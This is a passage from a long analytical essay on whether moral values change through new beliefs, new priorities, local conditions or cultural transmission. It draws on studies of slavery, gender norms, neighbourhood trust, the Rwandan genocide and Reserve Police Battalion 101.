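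Brandt looked for beliefs that would make the practice seem less cruel, such as that animals cannot feel pain or that an afterlife would make up for their suffering. His informants held neither belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, and he concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude". This is decent evidence, but Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about, and adults do not approve of everything they let children do.

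The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea against Brandt in 1997. She argued that acts get their meaning from a whole way of life, so an outsider can't be certain that the Hopi and white Americans were judging the same thing. She thought this might make it impossible to establish a deep disagreement between cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this would make it just as hard to show from interviews that cultures fundamentally agree. That is a fair defence of interviewing in general, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the Hopi case.

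In 2008 the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias proposed testing such cases one at a time, looking for disagreements that persist after ignorance of the facts, self-interest and faulty reasoning have been ruled out. One of their examples comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version he had killed a man who taunted him in a bar about sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Southern employers replied more sympathetically to the killer than northern ones did, but replies to the thief did not differ by region.

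Employers in both regions had read the same facts, but they may have assumed different additional ones. Nisbett and Cohen trace the southern code of honour to herders who lived beyond the reach of the law, where a man who ignored an insult could expect to lose his animals. A southerner who still expects backing down to bring trouble may value fighting only as a means to safety. Critics cited in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) also suspect that southerners are just more willing to forgive such a killing, without thinking it right.

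Doris and Plakias give another example, from then-unpublished data, that controls more tightly for factual beliefs. Chinese and American students read about a town whose authorities framed an innocent man for murder to prevent a deadly riot. The Americans, all of European descent, tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

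Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople for the man's punishment, so they seem to have cared about his liberty too. Both groups may value liberty and peace and differ only in how much of one they would give up for the other. That may be a minor disagreement to a philosopher asking whether morality is objective, but it matters for the question of what culture carries, because how people weigh one thing against another is a large part of their values.

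Such differences also occur between neighbours. A 2010 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas do not judge causing a harm to be worse than letting the same harm happen, while urban Maya nearby judge it to be substantially worse. Genes are unlikely to explain a difference between two groups of Maya living so close together.

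### Two explanations for one choice

A small model shows why behaviour alone can't settle whether values or beliefs have changed. Suppose people judge an act by adding up the consequences they expect, each multiplied by how much they care about it:

score = sum of (value weight × believed consequence)

A British household in 1787 is deciding whether to buy sugar grown by enslaved people. It gives its own enjoyment a weight of 1 and expects 6 units of it. It gives their suffering a weight of 0.5 and believes its purchases cause 4 units of it. The score is (1 × 6) − (0.5 × 4) = 4, which is above zero, so the household buys the sugar.

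By 1792 it has stopped. Perhaps it now cares four times as much:

(1 × 6) − (2 × 4) = −2

Or perhaps it cares no more than before, but has read the campaigners' pamphlets and believes the harm is four times as great:

(1 × 6) − (0.5 × 16) = −2

The grocer loses the customer under either explanation, because the household's choice depends only on the weight multiplied by the belief. To tell the explanations apart, an observer has to hold the belief fixed. For example, a trusted witness could persuade the household that the harm was only 4 units after all. Or someone could ask the household to give up 3 units of enjoyment to relieve hardship among freed slaves in London. Everyone agrees that this hardship amounts to 4 units.

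| Situation | Household with a new weight | Household with a new belief |
|---|---|---|
| Buying sugar in 1792 | −2, refuses | −2, refuses |
| Buying sugar after learning that the harm is only 4 | −2, still refuses | 4, buys again |
| Giving up 3 to relieve hardship of 4 | 5, gives | −1, does not give |

Historians can't run this experiment on people in the past, but they can look for periods when a belief changed and the moral judgment didn't, or the reverse.

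### Slavery

Defenders of slavery relied heavily on claims of fact. They argued that Africans were naturally inferior, that the Bible approved of slavery, and that abolition would ruin the country. Robert Norris, a Liverpool slave trader, told an official inquiry in 1788 that crews perfumed the captives' quarters with frankincense and lime juice.

Claims like Norris's lost credibility before the law changed, as campaigners published evidence of what the ships were like. Clarkson also used crew lists to show that British sailors died in large numbers on these voyages, which undercut the claim that the trade trained men for the navy. This part of the history fits a change in what people believed.

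The belief in racial inferiority hardly changed, since almost every European abolitionist shared it. Thomas Jefferson explained in an 1809 letter why people could condemn slavery without giving up this belief. He wrote that whatever the talents of Black people, they were no measure of their rights, and that Isaac Newton's superior mind had not made him the owner of anyone else. Jefferson himself owned slaves until he died, so condemning slavery did not always change a person's conduct.

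People could also turn against slavery without first rejecting the other two claims. The Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose business if it was abolished. People who revered the same scripture disagreed about slavery, and American Methodists and Baptists split into northern and southern churches over it in the 1840s. Better information about the ships therefore explains some of the new opposition, but many people must also have given more weight to the suffering of those they still considered inferior.

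### Homosexuality

Psychiatrists changed their beliefs about homosexuality well before most Americans changed their moral judgment of it. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that experts could not tell gay men from straight men by their personality tests. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. Yet the share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" was no lower in 1991 than in 1980. Many people may not have known or believed the psychiatrists' new view, and the AIDS epidemic gave them a new reason to associate gay men with disease.

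Beliefs about whether people choose to be gay fit the opinion polls better, but only partly. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought that people are born gay rose from 13 percent in 1977 to 51 percent in 2015. But it stayed at around 40 percent from 2001 to 2012, while support for same-sex marriage kept rising. People can also believe that being gay is not a choice and still disapprove of gay sex. In its 1992 catechism, the Catholic Church taught that gay people do not choose their condition, but it still condemned sex between them.

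The effect of knowing gay people could come from a change in what someone believes or in how much weight they give different values, and surveys that record only whether they support same-sex marriage don't show which. Researchers could help separate the two by asking people, before and after a relative comes out to them, what they think gay couples are like and whether they would still object if those couples harmed nobody.

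### Animals

In the seventeenth century, some followers of the philosopher René Descartes held that animals were machines that felt nothing. Few other people seem to have agreed, and anyone who watched a bull fight dogs would have found it hard to miss the bull's pain. When Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, he expected his readers to know that they can. The growth of sympathy for animals in the following decades therefore looks more like a change in how much people cared about animal suffering than a change in whether they believed it existed.

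Surgery on newborn babies, by contrast, changed when beliefs about their pain did. Until the 1980s many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought newborns hardly felt pain. In 1987 the doctor Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published evidence that newborns did react to pain and recovered better with proper anaesthesia. Surgical practice changed within years, without anyone first having to start caring about babies.

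New facts have had less effect on how people treat the animals they eat. In 2022 the British Parliament extended legal recognition of sentience to crabs, lobsters and octopuses after a scientific review found strong evidence for it. The law did not itself stop cooks from boiling lobsters alive.

### Convenient facts

The decision model treats beliefs and weights as separate, but people may believe something because it suits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that self-interest can make people resist moral views that would put them in the wrong. Wilberforce said the same of the slave traders in 1789, when he told the House of Commons that interest could draw a film across a man's eyes as thick as total blindness.

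The timing of the pro-slavery claims supports him. Many slaveholders of Jefferson's generation called slavery an evil that they could not safely end. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". No discovery in between had shown that slavery was kinder than people had thought. But cotton had become the country's leading export, and abolitionists had begun to attack slaveholders as sinners. Southern writers also defended slavery with factual claims that contradicted each other. Some said that Africans were descended from Noah's son Ham and lay under a biblical curse, and others that they were a separate species that shared no ancestors with whites. Since these writers used incompatible claims to defend the same conclusion, at least some of them probably reached the conclusion first.

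Psychologists have produced the effect on a small scale. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian and colleagues asked meat-eaters to rate the mental abilities of a cow or a sheep. Those who read that the animal would be killed for food gave lower ratings than those who read that it would spend its life grazing. The animals were the same in both descriptions, so the prospect of eating them must have influenced what people believed about them.

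Better information will do little to change a verdict that rests on motivated beliefs, because people who lose one convenient fact can look for another. But holding such beliefs does not by itself show that people have unusual values. Slave traders and the people who petitioned against them both wanted money and wanted to think well of themselves, but many of the petitioners could condemn the trade without giving up their livelihoods. Had they lived in Liverpool, where thousands of people depended on the trade, some of them might have found Norris's story about the frankincense convincing.

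## Could one fixed moral psychology produce different values in different conditions?

Liverpool's slave merchants and Manchester's petitioners may have had the same innate psychology and differed only in how they made their living. If so, a Liverpool merchant might have signed the petition had he grown up in Manchester. In such explanations, values changed while genes stayed constant, but people copied few of their new values from one another.

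### A world of jukeboxes

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave this idea its best-known form in 1992. As Boyd and Richerson recount in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, they asked readers to imagine jukeboxes that all hold the same large stock of records and play one according to local conditions. Every jukebox in Brazil would play one tune, and every jukebox in England another. A jukebox shipped from Rio to London would soon play the English tune. An observer might conclude that it had learned the tune from its neighbours, although it had held every tune from the start.

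Tooby and Cosmides called differences of this kind evoked culture, as distinct from culture that people acquire from those around them, which is what most people mean by the word. Nettle and Heintz point out that Tooby and Cosmides considered the jukebox an unrealistically extreme case. The jukebox example shows only that a difference between groups doesn't prove that people learned from one another.

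In practice the two kinds mix. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer studied beliefs about ghosts among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon. Fang children have to hear from other people that ghosts exist and have minds, but nobody needs to tell them that ghosts can see and want things, because children assume this of anything with a mind.

### Security, disease and threat

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued from the 1970s onwards that people who grow up taking survival for granted become more tolerant and care less about strict rules, while those who grow up poor or in danger stay closer to their own group and its traditions. He thought these priorities mostly form in youth, so he expected a country's values to lag decades behind its prosperity, until the generation that grew up secure replaced its parents.

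That is too slow for the acceptance of same-sex relations in the United States, where 27 of the 47 points of change came from people born in the same years changing their views. Inglehart later attributed fast changes like this one to conformity, arguing that once tolerance becomes the majority view, the pressure to fit in starts to favour it. He may be right, but people who conform take their values from others, so the fast part of the change would still be transmission.

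The evolutionary psychologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill emphasise disease. Strangers can bring infections, so a psychology that made people wary of outsiders wherever infection was common could have protected them. Fincher and Thornhill found that cultures with more parasites tend to be more xenophobic and authoritarian. But places with a lot of disease are often also poor, which makes the effects of disease and poverty hard to separate. Neighbouring countries also share a history as well as a climate, so a hundred countries provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests. The theory also fits badly with the sharp fall in American condemnation of gay sex between 1991 and 1993, when deaths from AIDS were still rising.

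The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, consider disease together with other dangers. They start with water fleas, some of which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. The armour protects them but slows them down and uses energy. Hostility to outsiders also has drawbacks, because people lose trade, allies and marriage partners. Evolution would therefore have favoured people who became hostile only where outsiders seemed dangerous.

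On this view, an inclusive morality is a "luxury good" that spreads widely and lasts only where people have escaped the worst disease, violence and scarcity. When threats return, people would be expected to become more exclusive again, which could help explain how moral restraint collapses. Buchanan and Powell compare the mechanism to a dial, since moralities can be more or less inclusive, and add that safety makes inclusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. The philosopher Sauer objects that this view concedes too much to pessimists about moral progress, because inclusion would then be unrealistic in the places where it matters.

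Buchanan and Powell's theory also depends on cultural transmission more than the water flea analogy suggests. A flea has to detect the predator's chemicals, but a person can hear from a neighbour or read in a newspaper that outsiders are dangerous, whether or not they are. Their experimental evidence also supports a role for transmission. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger rejects the offer. People from communities with developed markets tend to treat strangers more fairly. Buchanan and Powell explain this by saying that norms of fairness spread through cultural selection where markets rewarded them, which involves more than local conditions triggering a built-in response.

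Timing is another difficulty. Their earlier article, *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress*, describes people as detecting signs of threat during development. If those signs shape people's values mainly in childhood, their account, like Inglehart's, has trouble explaining adults who changed their minds in middle age.

The psychologist Nicolas Baumard applies similar reasoning to economic history. In *Psychological origins of the Industrial Revolution*, he argues that England before industrialisation was already richer than any earlier society. He thinks that because human brains adjust to the resources around them, this affluence made people more patient, optimistic and trusting, and less materialistic, and that these changes encouraged innovation.

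Haushofer (2019) replies that such claims need causal evidence and good psychological measurements, and that neither exists for this period. The evidence would also fit an economic explanation in which people's budgets changed but their psychology did not. A weaver with savings can spend a year on an invention that might fail, while an equally patient weaver without savings can't.

### The daughters of immigrants

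Children of immigrants provide a better test because they grow up in the same country as their classmates, but with parents whose norms come from elsewhere. If conditions alone determined values, the parents' origins should make no difference once other circumstances are equal.

The economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli tested this with American-born women in the 1970 census whose parents were immigrants. Women worked more if their families came from countries where more women had worked in 1950, and they had more children if their families came from countries with higher birth rates.

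Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, traced one such difference back to farming. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working with a hoe or digging stick and is harder to combine with looking after children. The economist Ester Boserup had suggested in 1970 that ploughing therefore sent men to the fields and kept women at home, and that people came to see this arrangement as natural. Attitudes to women's work vary widely between countries, with 3.6 percent of people in Iceland and 99.6 percent in Egypt agreeing that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce.

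Societies that already wanted women at home might have been more willing to adopt the plough. To deal with this, Alesina and colleagues compared peoples whose ancestral land suited wheat, barley and rye with peoples whose land suited millet and sorghum, which benefit much less from ploughing. Ancestral plough use, as predicted from the land, was still associated with fewer women working today. This comparison is valid only if the type of cereal affected gender roles through the plough alone.

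They then looked at American-born daughters of immigrants surveyed between 1994 and 2011, comparing women in the same state with similar schooling. Those whose parents came from plough-using societies were 4.3 to 6.2 percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one than those whose parents came from societies without the plough. Among married women the gap was 9.4 to 13.6 points. Wives were also 4.5 to 6.5 points less likely to be in the workforce if their husband's family came from a plough-using society.

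These women had probably never seen anyone plough a field for a living, so they can't have held the norm in response to the conditions that may have produced it. Living conditions could still differ between immigrant groups, since immigrants often settle near people from the same country and recreate some of its institutions. Immigrants are also not a random sample of the people they left behind.

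Daughters also inherit their parents' genes, so the comparison doesn't rule out a genetic difference. But plough-using societies have changed too quickly for genes to be the main influence on women's work. Europe and North America have a long history of ploughing, yet many more women there took jobs in the second half of the twentieth century. By 2000 the United States ranked 47th of 181 countries in the share of women in the workforce. A norm inherited from farming can evidently last for generations after people stop farming, but become much weaker.

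### Less than an hour in another neighbourhood

An experiment in Newcastle upon Tyne points in the other direction. In *Being there*, Nettle, Pepper and colleagues (2014) chose two neighbourhoods a few kilometres apart and similar in size and layout. One was affluent, while the other was among the most deprived 1 percent in England and had six times as much violent crime. About 320 residents rated, from 1 to 10, how much they trusted people they met for the first time and people they knew personally. A smaller group of 65 also completed a checklist measuring paranoia, defined as the belief that others intend to harm you.

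Nettle and colleagues then randomly assigned 52 student volunteers, who lived in neither neighbourhood, to visit one of the two. A minibus or taxi dropped them off, and they walked around for up to about 45 minutes delivering questionnaires. Back at the vehicle, they answered the same questions as the residents, supposedly for a separate study.

| Average score | Affluent neighbourhood | Deprived neighbourhood |
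|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers, residents | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Trust in strangers, visitors | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Paranoia, residents | 24.8 | 30.6 |
| Paranoia, visitors | 26.1 | 29.6 |
| Trust in people they know, residents | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Trust in people they know, visitors | 7.6 | 8.0 |

The residents' averages are adjusted for age, sex and where people grew up. The students' short walk produced about three-quarters of the difference in trust in strangers that Nettle and colleagues found between residents. The students had no time to absorb a local tradition, and many may not have spoken to anyone who lived there.

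This evidence is suggestive but weak. Together, the three measures differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.02), but none of them did so alone. Nobody measured the students' attitudes beforehand, so the walk may have made one group more trusting, the other less, or both. Just before the questionnaire, the students also had to write down what they thought of the neighbourhood, which may have strengthened the neighbourhood's effect on their answers. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a few hours.

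Even a strong result would tell us little about terminal values. Trust in strangers is largely a belief about how they will behave, and a student who has just walked past signs of crime has new evidence about that. The experiment doesn't show that anyone came to care less about other people. Residents of the deprived area also had less trust in people they knew than residents of the affluent area did. Visitors showed no such difference, so living somewhere for years seems to affect this kind of trust in a way that a visit doesn't.

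### Did prosperity come first?

If prosperity evokes liberal values, it should come before them. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018) tested this order in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, using surveys from 109 countries between 1990 and 2014. They grouped people by decade of birth and treated each group's answers as a record of its period. This let them trace how little religion mattered in each country over a hundred years and compare it with national income per head.

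The decline of religion came before the rise in income. A one-standard-deviation increase in secularisation was associated with income per head about $1,000 higher after ten years and $5,000 higher after thirty, in 1990 dollars. Earlier income did not predict later secularisation. When Ruck and colleagues added a measure of tolerance, based on attitudes to matters such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality, it predicted later income better than secularisation did.

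Their method assumes that people keep the values of their youth, or at least that the gaps between generations stay the same. They checked this across surveys and found the gaps stable in about 90% of countries. Still, someone born in the 1910s was at least 70 when first surveyed and may have changed their mind about homosexuality along with everyone else. National income is also a poor measure of how safe people feel. Vaccines, clean water and pensions can make childhood and old age safer before a country becomes rich, so Inglehart could accept the result and still argue that security came first.

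The study counts against the simple view that people become liberal because their incomes rise. It fits better with the second half of Baumard's argument, that a change in outlook leads to economic growth. But Ruck and colleagues caution that something else could have changed both values and incomes, with values responding faster.

### Why neither explanation works alone

Evocation has the most trouble explaining arbitrary content. Jews keep the Sabbath from Friday evening to Saturday evening, while most Christians worship on Sunday, and no difference in safety, wealth or disease explains which day a family considers holy. Conditions could evoke a belief in a particular holy day only if evolution had already built that belief into the mind.

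Complicated content is just as hard to evoke. Boyd and Richerson argue that people build institutions and technologies by making small additions to what others left behind. The mariner's compass began with Chinese diviners placing polished magnetic spoons on smooth surfaces, and took centuries of changes in China and Europe to reach its modern form. They make the same point about religion with the example of Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who combined Protestantism with Masonry, treasure-hunting magic and other existing ideas. If no single mind could invent such things from scratch, local conditions can't evoke them in every mind.

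Societies in similar conditions also hold different norms. In census data on 4.5 million women in eight countries, Alesina and colleagues compared ethnic groups living in the same district. Women from groups with a history of ploughing were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce. The pattern held in every country except Mongolia and the Philippines.

Pure transmission has the opposite problem, because it doesn't explain why unrelated societies arrive at similar norms. Buchanan and Powell point out that herding peoples around the world tend to develop codes of honour like the one in the American South. Chance copying would not keep producing the same code in the same circumstances. Yet herders' descendants in the South kept much of the code long after most of them had stopped herding. The spread of liberal attitudes in recent decades is harder to interpret, because people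 in the countries involved watch each other's films and read each other's books. People in different places may also find the same arguments convincing.

The most plausible explanation is that people learn norms from one another, and that their conditions affect which of those norms they accept. In its simplest form:

share who hold a norm = share who encounter it × chance that someone who encounters it accepts it

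Suppose 40 percent of people who encounter a norm of tolerance accept it when they feel safe, but only 10 percent do when they feel threatened.

| | 10% encounter the norm | 80% encounter the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe society | 4% hold it | 32% hold it |
| Threatened society | 1% hold it | 8% hold it |

Safety matters greatly here, but the threatened society where most people have encountered the norm has twice as many supporters as the safe society where few have. Scotland's sudden enthusiasm for petitions against the slave trade looks like a move from the left column to the right, since far more people heard the case while their living conditions hardly changed. The two columns would be identical if values were purely evoked by conditions, and the two rows would be identical if values were purely transmitted.

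The real process is more complicated because the terms affect each other. Nettle and Heintz point out that experience reshapes the mind, as when learning to read puts older brain circuits to a new use. People also influence one another, so two communities that start out almost alike can end up with very different traditions. Once a tradition exists, it changes the conditions in which the next generation grows up, as when a law against slavery changes what children see adults do.

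### What anyone would have to record

These explanations differ in what someone would need to preserve to rebuild human values later, in a machine or anywhere else. If evocation explained everything, a complete description of the innate psychology, including the rules that connect conditions to responses, would be enough without any cultural records. But whoever used the description would still have to choose the conditions, and the same psychology would produce generous people in one simulated childhood and suspicious people in another.

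If cultural transmission fully explained people's values, reproducing those values would require only a record of their norms, stories and practices, including those that people teach by example and never write down, and a learner able to absorb them. Nobody would need to know whether the people who held these norms had been rich or hungry.

The mixed explanation requires both records and the connection between them, meaning which norms people encountered, in what conditions, and how readily they accepted them. Opinion polls and books from a single period mostly show only which norms people ended up holding. If 8 percent of a society hold a tolerant norm, perhaps 80 percent encountered it and a tenth of those accepted it, or 20 percent encountered it and two-fifths of those accepted it. In the first society, better living conditions might lead many more people to accept the norm, while in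 the second, most people have not yet encountered it.

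## How can moral restraint collapse within months?

Most of the changes described so far ran towards restraint or wider sympathy, and took decades. The reverse can happen in days. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Over the next hundred days or so, soldiers, militias and ordinary members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. In the district of Maraba, killing did not begin for nearly two weeks. It started the day after the country's new president visited, and within four days most of the local Tutsi were dead, as Danning (2018) recounts in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*

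Collapses like this test the idea that inclusive values are innate or build up steadily. If nearly everyone developed a horror of killing neighbours that held in all conditions, it should have held in Maraba. If sympathy were learned and had grown with each generation, it should have taken years to lose. But a quick recovery would also raise doubt about whether values had changed at all, since people who kill in April and live peacefully a year later may have had the same values throughout.

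Four explanations are possible, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Changed values: people came to want the victims dead, or stopped caring about them | They kill when nobody is watching, and still approve years later |
| Coercion and fear: they killed to save themselves | They stop once the threat has gone, and those who refuse suffer for it |
| Conformity: they disliked killing but would not break with their companions | Killers come in clusters, and hold back when alone |
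| Old values, new enemy: they cared about their own side as before and thought it was in danger | They call the killing defence or punishment, and stay loyal to their own people |

### Who killed in Rwanda

Some Rwandan officials spoke of three million perpetrators, which would have been every Hutu adult in the country. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) estimated a far lower number by asking perpetrators how many people had joined their attacks. In 15 prisons, he interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, most of them chosen at random.

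On average, an attack involved 22 people from each cellule, the smallest administrative unit. Straus estimated that the genocide reached 5,852 cellules, which gives 22 × 5,852 = 128,744 people. Because the groups changed from day to day, he raised the average to between 30 and 35. He then added 10,000 soldiers and other armed men, and subtracted some people for areas with few Tutsi or an early rebel victory. His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. That is an unusually large number for a genocide, but about five out of six Hutu men in that age range did not join an attack.

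A small minority of the participants probably did most of the killing. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they killed 126,000 people, a quarter of the total. About 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots would then have killed the other 374,000, nearly 19 each. Straus thinks the exact figures are likely wrong but the general picture is right. Prisoners had good reason to understate their killings, so the ordinary participants' share may have been larger.

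In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus also reports that the prisoners said they took part because of intimidation by other Hutu, obedience, fear of the war, revenge, anger, personal rivalries, and the hope of loot or land. Local leaders and violent young men usually started the killing, then went from house to house or to markets and bars to recruit others. Only one man in the sample said he had attacked on his own. In *The Order of Genocide*, Straus concludes that fear and intimidation among Hutu were the main causes. A Tutsi-led rebel army was advancing at the time, which is the kind of danger that Buchanan and Powell expect to make people hostile to outsiders.

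Convicted killers have an obvious motive for saying they were afraid or had no choice. Many of the former perpetrators whom Emilie Caspar interviewed in Rwanda and Cambodia said they had followed orders, and Straus (2017) later questioned whether researchers can understand such killings. Unflattering admissions are easier to believe. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) quotes one killer who said the work was tiring and often disgusting, but paid better than farming a small plot of poor land. He seems to have had ordinary wants and to have learned that nobody would punish him for robbing and killing Tutsi.

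### Did the radio do it?

If radio broadcasts turned peaceful Rwandan farmers into killers, culture can change people's values in weeks. People usually blame RTLM, a station that Hutu extremists founded in 1993. Its presenters called Tutsi cockroaches and told Hutu they must kill or be killed.

RTLM's founders may have put the transmitters where people already hated Tutsi, so comparing villages that could receive the station with villages that couldn't isn't enough. Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by using Rwanda's hills, which can block the signal to one village but not to another at the same altitude and distance from the transmitter. He used maps and radio engineers' software to estimate how much of each of 1,065 villages had reception. Then he compared villages within the same district, adjusting for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The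 remaining differences in reception were close to accidental.

Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violent crimes, about 509,000 in all. Villages with one standard deviation more radio coverage (about 23 percent of a village's area) had 12 to 13 percent more prosecutions. He attributes some 51,000 prosecutions nationwide, or 10 percent, to the station. A second station that did not call for killing had no such effect, so access to radio alone was not the cause.

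Much of the effect seems to have been indirect. He attributes 16,000 of the roughly 22,000 extra prosecutions for organised militia violence to reception in neighbouring villages, which suggests that listeners recruited people who had not heard the broadcasts.

The courts prosecuted more than twice as many people as Straus counts as perpetrators, so the 10 percent is a share of prosecutions, not of deaths. Straus also doubts that the radio recruited most of the killers. When he asked prisoners whether it had led them to take part, 85 percent said no, although blaming it would have given them an excuse. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. But a man whose neighbour recruited him could truthfully say that the radio wasn't the reason, even if the neighbour had been listening to it.

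Danning, who wrote his critique while working for an American free-speech organisation, objects that radio reception is a poor measure of who listened. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, at markets and at other people's houses, and may have carried sets to hillside fields where the signal was better. He also found that Yanagizawa-Drott's model predicted the level of violence in a village just as well without the radio data. These points weaken the result less than they seem to. Random errors about who was listening would normally hide an effect rather than create one, and a real difference of 12 percent can be of little help in predicting which of two villages was more violent.

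Newer data are a bigger problem. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used what they consider more accurate measures of radio coverage and participation. Violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage, but they found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. The radio may therefore have had more influence on when people started killing than on how many did. For example, people already willing to kill could have heard on the radio that the authorities were on their side, which would have changed their beliefs about their situation but not their values.

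### The policemen from Hamburg

In Rwanda, people who refused were often in real danger, since militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. Coercion is easier to separate from the other explanations in the case of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland. It had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged workers from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to kill the Jews of the village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The others spent the day rounding up and shooting some 1,500 people.

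In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of the battalion never became killers. He then considers why the rest did. War had not brutalised them beforehand, because most had never fired at an enemy. Nobody had selected them for the killing, and they were unlikely candidates for it. They also had little to fear from refusing. In hundreds of trials after the war, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which a man who refused to kill unarmed civilians suffered the severe punishment that the defendants said was certain.

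Browning gives most weight to conformity. A man who stepped out left his comrades to do a horrible job without him, and risked looking weak or superior. Some men who shot when assigned to also let people live when no one was checking, as we would expect if they were conforming.

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, Goldhagen studied the same battalion and concluded that its members killed because they thought it was right. He argued that most Germans had long believed that Jews were a menace, and that millions more would have done the same if the state had given them the job. He rejected coercion and social pressure as the main cause.

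The two historians even disagree about Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann, who led one of the battalion's companies. Goldhagen opens his book with Hoffmann's written refusal to sign a pledge not to steal or plunder, which Hoffmann considered an insult to his honour as a decent German soldier. Goldhagen argues that a man who could defy that order could have defied others, so Hoffmann must have approved of the killing. Browning describes a man who suffered from stomach cramps, brought on at least partly by the murders, and hid them from his superiors to keep his command.

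Both descriptions may be accurate. Hoffmann still had moral standards during a genocide, and applied them to property. But Goldhagen's explanation is too narrow, because the same regime also found staff to murder disabled Germans, and auxiliaries from the Soviet Union, who had not grown up in German culture, did some of the shooting alongside the battalion. Browning's explanation is incomplete, because conformity explains why a man does what his companions do, but not why the group shot when all of them could have refused. But he also names war and racial stereotypes as two things that had already put Jews outside what he calls the community of human obligation.

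### Towns that remembered

Some of that hostility was very old. When the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in 1348–50, many towns accused Jews of causing it and massacred them. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated*, found that German towns that had pogroms then saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s, and more votes for the Nazi Party, than towns that did not. After 1933, the towns with medieval pogroms also had more deportations and attacks on synagogues, and their residents wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

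Most German towns expelled their Jews in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, so for many generations people there can have had few Jewish neighbours on whom to base an opinion. They must have learned their hostility from parents, sermons, plays and stories. Genes passed down in families that stayed in one place could in principle also explain why the hostility persisted, and both explanations fit the finding that it persisted less in cities with more immigration. It also persisted less in cities with a lot of trade. This fits a learned attitude better, because trade gives people a reason to drop a prejudice without changing who lives there, although trading cities also attract newcomers.

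If hatred of Jews survived for six centuries in some places, the apparent collapse of values after 1933 came partly from people acting on an old value once they had the chance. The same towns had gone for long periods without massacring anyone, though, and Voigtländer and Voth's evidence does not explain why that ended in the twentieth century.

### Killing as a duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most people who hurt others feel entitled or obliged to do it, to protect their group, enforce respect or avenge a wrong. On this account, killers need not have lost their morals, because their morality may not forbid what they did. The account fits the Zurich butcher who stabbed a man for insulting his family around 1400 well. It would also fit a Rwandan who believed that his Tutsi neighbours were helping the rebels to enslave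 him.

*Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard, 2014) describes six ways ideologies can justify mass killing. Treating the victims as less than human is only one of them. Others include calling the victims guilty, calling them dangerous, and praising the killers as brave and loyal.

Killers may say these things afterwards to excuse themselves. Fiske and Rai's theory also doesn't fit the looters well, since the man who compared killing with farming did not claim to be doing his duty.

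Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested the difference between these two kinds of killer in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017). In some of their five experiments, people read about a stranger in either humanising or dehumanising language and said how willing they would be to harm him. Dehumanising language made them more willing to harm him for money, but not more willing to harm him for behaving immorally. People also began to see someone as less human, without any prompting, when they imagined hurting him for money but not when they imagined punishing him.

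Rai and colleagues explain that a person who wants to punish needs a victim who can deserve blame, feel pain and understand why it is happening. Someone who only wants the victim's money finds it easier not to think about any of that. Imagining harm in a survey is very different from killing someone with a machete, but the distinction makes sense of an apparent contradiction in the Rwandan broadcasts. RTLM's presenters called Tutsi cockroaches but also accused them of conspiring to seize power, which requires human intentions. The insult would have suited listeners who wanted a neighbour's cattle, while the accusation would have suited those who wanted justice or safety.

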